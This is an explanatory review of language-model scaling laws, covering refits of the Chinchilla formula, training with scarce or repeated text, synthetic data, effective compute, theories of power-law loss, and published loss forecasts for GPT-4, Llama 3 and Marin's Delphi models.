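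*Skaling* keeps a formula but lets model size and data interact in it, as they did in Kaplan and colleagues' formula. On one large set of runs, its error within the measured range was about half that of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, although both explained more than 99% of the variation in loss. The two formulas' errors were nearly equal in the furthest extrapolation, but when the fit used only an L-shaped selection of the runs, the error of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula in that extrapolation was six times as large.

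### Results that hold up

The advice to increase model size and data at about the same rate has the best support. The best model size grows as compute raised to the power 0.51 in the corrected fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, 0.50 to 0.52 in Porian and colleagues' new runs, and 0.49 in Pearce and Song's tiny models. Li and colleagues' fits vary more, so the evidence is strongest where researchers tuned each model and compared sizes directly at the same compute. DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2, which Porian and colleagues suspect came from repeating the data.

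Hoffmann and colleagues' criticism of models such as Gopher also holds, since every corrected estimate implies that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. A ratio near 20 tokens per parameter is well supported around Chinchilla's scale, but much less certain at compute budgets a hundred times larger.

The predicted decline in loss also holds up under re-analysis, provided the formula includes a floor, called the irreducible loss. Porian and colleagues trained one more model at about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, three times the largest budget in their fit, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted curve. The value of the floor is much less certain. Restoring the five runs that the Epoch team had left out raises their estimate of it from 1.82 to 1.89.

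## Experiments with scarce, repeated and better data

The 2020 and 2022 formulas treat every training token as new text, which may not stay realistic. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3%. A developer who runs short of text can repeat it, change the training method, generate more text with a model or choose the text more carefully.

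### Repeated passes

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025, first released in 2023) trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens and varied how often the data repeated. For a fixed compute budget, training for up to four epochs, or passes through the data, gave almost the same loss as training on fresh text. Each additional epoch helped less.

They described this decline with a quantity called effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text. For U unique tokens and R extra passes after the first, it is

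effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

The constant R* sets how slowly repetition loses its value. If R* is 15, for example, four epochs are worth 3.7 times the unique data, 16 epochs are worth 10.5 times, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16 times.

Under this formula repetition can become useless but never harmful. In practice it can do harm, and Kim and colleagues point out that the 2023 study left out most of the runs that overfitted when it fitted the formula. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. With enough repetition the loss rose, and it rose sooner for larger models. Their formula counts repeated tokens as new in Hoffmann and colleagues' data term, then adds a penalty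 for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and the number of parameters per unique token. P measures how badly a given training method overfits. This version has only one new constant but fitted much better than the effective-data formula, even on Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens more directly. They compared each repeated run with a single pass over the same text and with a run on the same number of fresh tokens. In models of 23 million to 361 million parameters, a token in the second pass was worth between 87% and 102% of a fresh one. But when they could compare a repeated run with a single pass, the repeated run ended with a higher loss about a quarter of the time.

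The extra loss compared with fresh text at equal compute was about 0.0203 × (R × N/U)^1.07 bits per byte of text, close to the penalty Lovelace and colleagues found. The table applies this formula to a model that processes 20 tokens per parameter in total, including repeats.

| Epochs | R × N/U | Extra loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 0.061 |
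| 16 | 12 | 0.29 |

When the total amount of training is fixed, four epochs raise loss only a little and 16 raise it a lot, because more repetition means both more passes over the same text and less unique text.

The ratio R × N/U also explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate less repetition. With a billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's 127-million-parameter model reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs and their 2-billion-parameter model after about 4. When Chai and Xiong increased the unique text in proportion to model size, the best number of epochs for web text stayed near 4 at every size.

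The effect of repetition also depends on the order of the data and the kind of text. Replaying each portion of the data several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spacing the repeats out. Repetition did more harm with computer code, which is more predictable than prose. After 16 epochs, a small model's loss on code was 0.16 above its minimum, while its loss on books had not risen.

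### Dividing compute when text is fixed

A developer with a fixed collection of text can use extra compute for more passes over it or a larger model. Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each formula recommends for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
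| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

The best of these models processed only 0.7 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 that developers use as a rule of thumb when text is plentiful.

Muennighoff and colleagues had advised the opposite, recommending smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the underlying formula, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. With those constants, the formula explained 71% of the variation in loss among Muennighoff and colleagues' single-epoch runs. With constants fitted to those single-epoch runs, it explained 99%, and the two analyses agree when the refitted constants are used.

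Chai and Xiong give slightly different advice. Based on their fit, they recommend increasing model size and epochs at about the same rate until the loss stops falling, at five or six epochs. After that, any use of extra compute within the range they tested raises the loss. But their range started at five tokens per parameter, so it excluded the larger models that did best for Lovelace and colleagues. They also trained without weight decay, a common safeguard against overfitting.

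### Getting more from the same text

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. Developers usually set its strength to about 0.1. Kim and colleagues searched for the best setting using only 200 million tokens of web text and models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the usual setting, their 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. The best setting for the larger models was 3.2, and with weight decay tuned for each size, the loss kept falling as the models grew:

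L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

Here N is in billions. The formula predicts that even an infinitely large model trained only on this text would have a loss of 3.43.

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models (an ensemble) lowered the limit further. Kim and colleagues also estimated how much more text the standard method would need to match each result.

| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Equivalent increase in text |
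|---|---|---|
| Standard training, best model found | 3.75 | 1 |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Unlimited number of models, unlimited model size | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

These limits are less certain than the measured losses. The first formula has three constants fitted to four model sizes, and the estimate for unlimited ensembles extrapolates twice, to infinitely many models and then to infinitely large ones. The team did train an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, which was equivalent to 3.75 times the text. The gain is therefore real with 200 million tokens, but Meta used 75,000 times as many for Llama 3.

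The team also continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while a model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Part of this advantage came from smaller batches, which the 73-billion-token run did not use. Smaller batches raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 34.5%.

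Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 cut their penalty P by about 70%. It also raised the loss on fresh text at every compute budget, so the stronger setting helps only when repetition is heavy. With 250 million unique tokens, the two settings performed equally well at around 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. When compute doubled from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, perplexity rose from 22.9 to 23.1 with the standard setting but fell from 21.7 to 20.3 with the stronger one. A developer who used only the standard setting might have concluded that more compute no longer helped.

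### The stock of public text

How soon these results matter for the largest models depends on how much text exists. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated for Epoch AI that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that developers would be training on all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

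The date when text runs out depends on how developers divide compute between model size and data. With compute-optimal training, the stock would be enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the researchers expected in 2028. With five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, text would run out by 2027, and with 100 times the ratio, by 2025. Recent open-weight models use about 20 times the ratio, so text would run out between 2025 and 2027 if the largest models did the same.

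In 2022 the same group predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. They later raised their estimate of the stock fivefold because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be at least as useful as books and scientific papers. The finding that models can learn from repeated text raised it by another factor of two to five.

Chai and Xiong's measurements roughly support that allowance for repetition. In their models, the average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after four or five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. At that average value, five epochs are equivalent to training once on 3 times as much unique text, and ten epochs to 5.5 times as much. But the stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes this gain, so repetition can't extend it further.

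Developers could also keep the data fixed and enlarge only the model. Villalobos and colleagues used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to calculate that this could lower the loss as much as using about 100 times more compute to scale the model and data together. After that, the loss would level off.

Counting new web pages overstates how much human text they add, because some contain AI-generated text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from web crawls between 2019 and 2026 and corrected for errors in AI-text detection. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 27.5% among the least-linked sites and 11.6% among the most-linked ones, so a developer can avoid some of this text by favouring prominent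 sites. The 24% includes pages with only light AI editing, so the loss of human text is smaller than that.

### Text written by models

Developers can also generate training text, and whether it helps depends on how they use it. 아시아경제's *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, a Korean newspaper article, describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers repeatedly trained models on text from earlier models. Within a few generations the output became gibberish, a decline researchers call model collapse. Rare cases disappeared first, much as fine detail is lost in a photocopy of a photocopy.

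Kim and colleagues avoided collapse by mixing real and generated text. They trained an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models on their 200 million tokens, used it to generate text without any prompt, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the real and generated text. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32 and the new model 3.36, while the best 300-million-parameter model trained in the ordinary way had 3.57. The new model kept most of the ensemble's advantage and needed an eighth of the compute to run.

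The team then used just one 300-million-parameter model as the teacher. A new model of the same size still did much better than the ordinary one, with a loss close to the 3.43 they had estimated for an infinitely large model. This is surprising, because the teacher had been trained only on the original text. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that the new model combines what the teacher learned with what it learns itself from the real text, so it behaves like a small ensemble.

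This experiment used a single generation and kept all the real text, so it doesn't contradict the *Nature* result. It shows that generated text can help a model learn more from a small data set, but it provides little evidence of how far the method could extend a supply of 300 trillion tokens. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues wrote that synthetic data had reliably improved abilities only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. In those fields, a program can often check an answer before it enters the training set.

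### Better data, better models and effective compute

Some improvements lower the loss without any extra text or compute. As with the network designs that Hestness and colleagues compared, it matters whether they shift the scaling curve or steepen it. A shift has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, g, at every scale, because it changes the reducible loss from (C₀/C)^α to (C₀/(g × C))^α. If a new method instead raises α from 0.15 to 0.18, its advantage over the old one grows with scale. At 100,000 times the compute where the two methods are equal, the old method needs 10 times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss. At 10 billion times, it needs 100 times as much.

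Kim and colleagues' methods seem to shift the loss curve without making it steeper. The exponent for data was between 0.23 and 0.24 for standard training, tuned weight decay and unlimited ensembles, and the estimated loss floors were also similar. If these estimates are right, the fivefold saving in text would persist for larger data sets. But each curve was fitted to only four data sets, the largest eight times the size of the smallest, so the fits could easily miss a small difference in the exponent.

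Forecasters often combine such gains with the growth of computing power in one number, called effective compute, which is the training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data since a reference date. Patel and Han (2026) provide figures for an example in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, to the much larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb.

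At 10¹⁹ FLOP, they found that better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient and better models 3.7 times. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so they can be multiplied as an approximation. A run with 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2025 would then have an effective compute of

10¹⁹ × 12.0 × 3.7 = 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

measured against 2019. Over six years that is a gain of about 1.9 times a year, of which data contributes 1.5 and models 1.24.

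Patel and Han could not compare losses, because the loss on any test text would favour models trained on similar text. They instead used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. This measure is noisier than loss, and it may overstate the quality of the newer text collections, since their makers sometimes chose pages by predicting which would improve a model's performance.

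The experiments also used about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3. The researchers suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good. Heavy filtering would also leave so little text that large models would have to train on it many times. Improvements to models, however, may bring a larger gain at large scale than the factor of 3.7, because many of them prevent failures that occur only in long runs on many processors.

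An estimate of algorithmic progress can also change with the size of the run. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so the switch to transformers has no single value in effective compute. An estimate that includes such a change holds only near the scale at which it was measured. The effect of a modest change can depend on scale too. When text is scarce, strong weight decay wastes compute on small budgets and saves it on larger ones.

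### Small new models and large old ones

Sara Hooker, a former Google Brain researcher, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that small recent models often beat much larger older ones, so size is a poor guide to performance. She went further in an interview with The Indian Express at the 2026 AI Impact Summit (*Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans*), saying that "scaling laws are broken now". She expects larger gains from training after pretraining and from systems that keep learning while in use. Her company, Adaption Labs, builds such systems, so she has a commercial interest in this view.

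Hooker's observation about small models is compatible with the scaling laws. A better method shifts the curve, so a new model can match an old one with far less compute. But the shifted curve still slopes downwards, so a larger model trained with the new method should do even better. To show that scaling had broken down, she would need to compare small and large models trained with the same recent method and find that the larger ones did no better.

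Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of training compute. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model is less than a twentieth the size of GPT-3, but training it took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3. Some small models that beat large predecessors therefore used more training compute.

Hooker's narrower claim is about what developers will pay for. When the interviewer told her that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still sees gains from pretraining, she conceded there might be some but doubted that anyone would quadruple the size of their model in the next year. A falling loss curve can't show whether developers will build models that large, because it doesn't include the price of compute or the gains available elsewhere.

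The experiments on scarce text give her more support, since they show that loss stops falling when developers enlarge a model without finding more text or changing the training method. Lovelace and colleagues got loss to fall with size again in their small models by changing a single setting. No one knows whether similar changes would work on trillions of tokens.

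## Theories of why loss falls as a power law

Fitting a curve to finished training runs gives little reason to trust the curve far beyond those runs. A theory might provide a reason, but it would have to explain why loss follows a power law, predict the exponent from something other than the loss curve, and predict where the law should stop holding. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counted at least three distinct explanations and described the causes as poorly understood. Researchers have since proposed several more explanations.

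### Cutting the data into cells

In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) start from ordinary curve fitting. Suppose a network has to learn a smooth function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1. With N parameters, it can divide the input space into about N small cubes and fit the function separately in each.

1. It takes s^−d cubes of side s to fill the space. So N = s^−d, which means that s = N^(−1/d).
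2. In each cube the network fits a linear approximation. The remaining error comes from the curvature of the function and is proportional to s².
3. The loss is the square of the error, so it is proportional to s⁴.
4. Substituting for s gives L ∝ N^(−4/d).

Networks made of rectified linear units, a simple and common type of artificial neuron, compute piecewise linear functions, which justifies step 2. If the network instead used a single constant value in each cube, the exponent would be only 2/d. Step 3 also applies to the reducible part of the cross-entropy loss, because that part grows as the square of small errors in the probabilities.

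Sharma and Kaplan take d to be the number of coordinates that matter for the prediction, because an image or a passage of text has thousands of inputs and counting them all would make the exponent almost zero. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold, and the number of coordinates needed is its intrinsic dimension.

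The dimension d determines both the exponent of the law and the range of model sizes it covers. With d = 8, halving the side of the cells takes 256 times as many parameters and cuts the loss 16-fold, so the exponent is 0.5. If the law holds while the reducible loss falls 100-fold, it covers a 10,000-fold range of model sizes at d = 8 and a 10²⁰-fold range at d = 40. The theory thus explains why power laws with small exponents hold over wide ranges of model size.

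To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan generated data with random "teacher" networks that depended on 2 to 19 inputs, then trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. They estimated d from the students' internal activity by comparing the distances from each data point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a fraction 2^−d of the points, or 25% in two dimensions and 0.1% in ten. The measured d was close to 4/α throughout. When they added a three-input teacher and a six-input teacher, the exponent matched that of the six-input teacher alone, as the theory predicts for a student that learns the two parts separately.

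The 4/d formula also fitted a small image classifier well, but it did not fit language models. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 implies 53 dimensions, while Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in the smallest GPT-2, using a method that usually underestimates dimensions above about 20. They point out that 4/d is strictly a lower limit on the exponent, because a function with some simple structure is easier to learn than a generic one. The mismatch now looks worse, because the 0.076 came from a fit with no term for irreducible loss. Epoch AI's corrected fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs has an exponent of 0.348, which implies only 11 or 12 dimensions. At 90 dimensions the lower limit is 0.044, about an eighth of that exponent, so the limit explains little about language.

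### Which resource is short

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to data. A network with far more parameters than data can fit every training example, and its error on a new example depends on how close the nearest training example is. D training examples on a d-dimensional surface lie roughly D^(−1/d) apart, so the same reasoning gives an exponent of about 4/d. The paper calls this resolution-limited scaling.

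Adding more of the plentiful resource has a different effect. When a model of fixed size has far more data than it needs, its loss approaches the best it can reach as D grows. The gap comes from random variation in the sample and shrinks as 1/D, whatever the data or architecture. Kaplan and colleagues had assumed this 1/D dependence in their joint formula. A similar argument applies to very wide networks trained on a fixed data set. Bahri and colleagues call this variance-limited scaling.

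| What grows | Far more data than parameters | Far more parameters than data |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Variance-limited, exponent 1 | Resolution-limited, exponent about 4/d |
| Model size | Resolution-limited, exponent about 4/d | Variance-limited, exponent 1 in width |

In experiments, the variance-limited exponents were close to 1 for several data sets, architectures and loss functions, though one set of tests used networks with only about 1,000 parameters and the other used only about 100 training examples. The resolution-limited exponents varied with the data. Merging the classes of an image collection into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images had a strong effect, so the rate of improvement seems to depend more on the images than on the labels. The relation between exponent and dimension was much less clear on real images than with artificial teachers.

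The two kinds of scaling occur together. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that the exponent for the scarce resource always depends on the data, while the exponent for the plentiful one is 1. A developer who adds only the plentiful resource therefore closes a small gap quickly and then gains almost nothing.

For linear models, Bahri and colleagues derived the exponent without assuming that the data lie on a surface. If the strength of patterns in the data falls as a power law in their rank i, as 1/i^(1+α), then the loss also falls as a power law, with exponent α in both dataset size and parameter count.

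### Discrete skills and crowded representations

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that prediction depends on many separate skills and facts, that a network either has each one or lacks it, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the k-th skill is useful with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), then the loss from all the skills after the n-th is proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, the reducible loss of a network with N parameters falls as N^−α. Loss falls more slowly with data, with an exponent of α/(α+1), because a skill must appear some minimum number of times in the training set. When the team trained a network on 500 artificial puzzles of unequal frequency, the network mastered each puzzle abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from real text was less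 clear-cut, because in Pythia, a family of public language models, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes. Each of those tokens would therefore have to depend on several skills.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) instead bases its explanation on the limited width of a network. A layer of width m describes each token with m numbers, so it can keep at most m features fully separate, but language has far more features. The researchers trained a small model to compress a list of features and then recover it. With strong weight decay, the model stored the most common features and dropped the rest, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With a setting that favoured storing every feature, the representations overlapped, which is called superposition. Random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap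 of 1/m, and the loss was accordingly proportional to 1/m unless the feature frequencies fell very steeply.

The skills account fits the measured exponents poorly. It implies a smaller exponent for data than for parameters. Given the parameter exponent of 0.348 in Epoch AI's fit, it predicts 0.258 for data, but the same fit gives 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the account can predict the parameter exponent accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. Michaud and colleagues also left out the irreducible loss when they estimated an exponent of 0.083 for Pythia. Barkeshli and colleagues included it when they refitted the same six losses, and their exponent was nearly twice as large. This weakens the match that Michaud and colleagues had tentatively found between the exponent and the frequencies of skills in text.

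Despite these problems, the idea of separate skills may still hold, even if the assumed frequencies are wrong. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work that split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that don't show in the average. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the account to explain why larger models gain less when text is scarce, since repeating a text adds no rare skills to it.

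Superposition fits the measured exponents better. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives a fitted width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for open-weight language models, close to the predicted 1. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, a summary of three papers, Liu adds that loss falls as 1/depth because similar layers average out one another's errors, and as training time to the power −1/3 because of the softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities. A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has N ≈ 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, N is proportional to m³, so a loss proportional to 1/m falls as N^(−1/3). In a fit to about 200 of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, the exponents were 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data.

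Matching an exponent is weak evidence for a mechanism, because an exponent of one third for parameters also follows from a 12-dimensional surface or from skills with a suitable spread of frequencies. The review notes that the measurements for superposition concern the final layer and do not show what governs the loss in the rest of the network. The source of the one-third law for training is also unsettled. Liu traces it to the softmax in the final layer, but *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) found the expected growth in scores in some attention heads (the parts of a transformer that draw on earlier tokens) and not in the final layer.

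### Predicting the exponent from text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues predict the exponent for data from two measured properties of a text. They propose that more data mainly helps a model use more of the preceding context.

1. Nearby tokens are more strongly correlated than distant ones. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^−β.
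2. In a sample of D tokens, the random noise in a measured correlation is about D^(−1/2). A model can use a token n places back only if the correlation stands out from the noise, so the longest usable context grows as D^(1/(2β)).
3. More context makes the next token less uncertain. The remaining uncertainty approaches its floor as n^−γ.
4. Putting the usable context into step 3 shows that the reducible loss falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

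The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach. The team tested this for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that errors at those lengths shrank faster than the predicted overall rate.

They measured the two properties in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ (uncertainty) | β (correlation) | Predicted exponent for data |
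|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, these values mean that doubling the usable context takes 3.4 times the data and cuts the reducible loss by 20%. The team then trained transformers on samples of increasing size. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their errors, using up to ten of the first 12 points for TinyStories and all eight for WikiText. In a stricter test, the team examined the loss separately for each context length. The loss curves differed widely, but they fell roughly onto a single curve when rescaled with the measured β and γ.

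The two collections have different exponents, both well below one third. This counts against any theory that predicts the same exponent for every text, at least when data is the only limit. Liu's one-third law concerns the length of training in a single pass over fresh text, so it could still hold there. The result also suggests that linear models are a poor guide to transformers, since Cagnetta and colleagues expect networks with fixed features to learn far too slowly within long contexts.

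The formula has no adjustable constants, but it can't yet replace training experiments. Long passages are too varied to estimate the uncertainty by counting, so the team measured γ with its own best trained model. Other kinds of network gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The usable context in these experiments was also only a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once.

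### Power laws from data that contain none

Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences with none of the structure of language. They made a random graph of 8,192 nodes, each linked to about 13 others, and generated sequences by moving repeatedly from a node to a randomly chosen neighbour. The transformers were trained to predict the next node. All nodes are about equally common in these walks, and the correlation between steps decays exponentially, so the data contain no power law.

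The loss still followed a power law. When the fits included a floor on the loss, the average exponent was 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The power-law fits had a mean squared error about 7 times smaller than the best exponential curves for parameters, and 24 times smaller for data. Sampling noise alone does not explain the exponent for data, because a program that only counted the moves between nodes would have an exponent of 1.

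The loss can therefore follow a power law even when the data does not. This counts against the theories based on linear models and against the skills account as a general explanation, since the skills account assumes that skill frequencies follow a power law. The researchers add that a sequence of separate tokens has no obvious smooth surface, so the geometric account does not seem to apply either. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula also assumes power laws in the text, so some other mechanism must produce the power law in the loss on random walks.

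The structure of the data still affects the exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on increasingly realistic text, starting with sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it. They used small transformers to generate text of intermediate complexity.

| Training data | Average exponent for parameters | Average exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences based on token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
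| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web pages | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The exponent for parameters is half as large for real text as for the simplest data, and most of the drop comes as soon as each token depends on more than one earlier token.

Power laws in the data may be enough to produce one in the loss, even if they are not necessary. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) studied a model that predicts each token from the previous one, using fixed random representations of limited width. They derived its loss from the width, the vocabulary size and how quickly token frequencies fall with rank. Experiments on two collections of real text closely matched the predicted curves.

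The random-walk result is somewhat uncertain. It depended on a careful search over training settings, and the fitted exponents changed with the range of data included. Fitting better than an exponential is also weak evidence for a power law, and other curves might have fitted equally well. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that perfect tuning at every size might remove the power law for parameters, since small models often fall short because they are hard to train rather than because they lack capacity.

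### Real transformers, floors and breaks

None of these theories starts from a full transformer trained as developers train it. Most derivations treat one resource as unlimited, but both parameters and data limit a compute-optimal run. The theories also mostly leave out warm-up, batch size and the optimiser, although re-analyses have shown that such choices can change a measured exponent. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is unclear how the theoretical models apply to large language models, and describes the contribution of learning dynamics as opaque.

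The theories do not predict the floor for real text either. Cagnetta and colleagues predict how fast the loss approaches its floor, but not how high the floor is. Liu argues that the terms for width, depth and training time will keep shrinking at any finite scale, but he has to estimate a constant in his formula from the loss curve. Sharma and Kaplan's theory would give the model size at which the law ends if researchers knew the entropy of the text and the dimension of its surface. In their experiments, the data had no entropy, so they had to choose an artificial floor.

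A break in the slope is just as hard to predict. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that the data might lie on a surface that is very thin in some directions, like a pancake. Small networks would fit the data as if the surface were flat, but beyond some size a network could improve further only by also resolving the thickness, and the exponent would change. This change could not be predicted from the losses of the small networks.

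Cagnetta and colleagues' approach might give advance warning of a change in the loss curve's slope, because correlations in a text can be measured without training a model. In WikiText, the correlations fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. By the team's formula, the slope should change once a model has enough data to use contexts longer than that, unless γ changes to compensate. Their experiments stopped before that point.

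## Loss measured on the largest models

Developers have no theory yet of how far a power law extends, so the most informative test is to predict a very large model's loss before training it, when the prediction can still turn out wrong. Losses compiled from finished models are weaker evidence, because data, network design and training methods usually change along with compute from one model to the next.

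### GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecast of a large model's loss. OpenAI trained smaller models with the same method, using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and measured their loss on internal code that was excluded from the training data. It then fitted a power law plus a constant to these losses. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the predicted value. An error of only 0.01 in the exponent would have changed the predicted reducible loss by about 10%, because the extrapolation covered a factor of at least 10,000 in compute.

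OpenAI published its forecast of GPT-4's loss together with the result, so outsiders can't confirm that the forecast came first. They also can't repeat the fit, because OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and absolute compute.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It found that the average of −ln(pass rate) over a group of problems fell roughly as a power law in compute, and extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A problem that a model solves in 10% of attempts contributes 2.3 to this average, and one it solves in half contributes 0.69. The value is infinite for a problem that a model never solves, so the method only works for problems that every model solves at least occasionally. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five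 groups but too optimistic for the easiest.

Extrapolating from smaller models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse on a task called Hindsight Neglect. In this task, a model judges whether someone's bet was sensible given what they knew, when a good bet lost or a bad one won by luck. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly.

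*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used scaling laws to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model. Its researchers trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters at compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and found the best size at each budget. They then extrapolated to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times the largest of these budgets, and predicted that the best model would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

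The recommended ratio was 41 tokens per parameter, twice the usual rule of thumb, which supports the view that the best ratio depends on the data and the training method. As with Chinchilla, a single run can't show whether a slightly different size would have been better. The team had noticed that loss became less sensitive to model size as compute budgets grew, so a moderate error in size would have raised the loss only slightly. The team also forecast the model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and slightly underestimated it.

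### Marin's public forecasts

Marin, a project that trains language models in public, registered its forecasts before the results were known. According to its *About Delphi*, Marin trained a family of models called Delphi at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP and used the smaller ones to predict the loss of the larger ones. The largest has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens. Its final loss came within 0.2% of a forecast based on runs with 300 times less compute.

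At 20 tokens per parameter, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that 300 times more compute would lower the loss from 2.41 to 2.03 at this scale. A 0.2% error in the loss would be 0.004, or about a hundredth of that fall, which is equivalent to misjudging the compute by roughly 11%. Marin used different data and a different tokenizer, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that its forecast predicted nearly all of the improvement.

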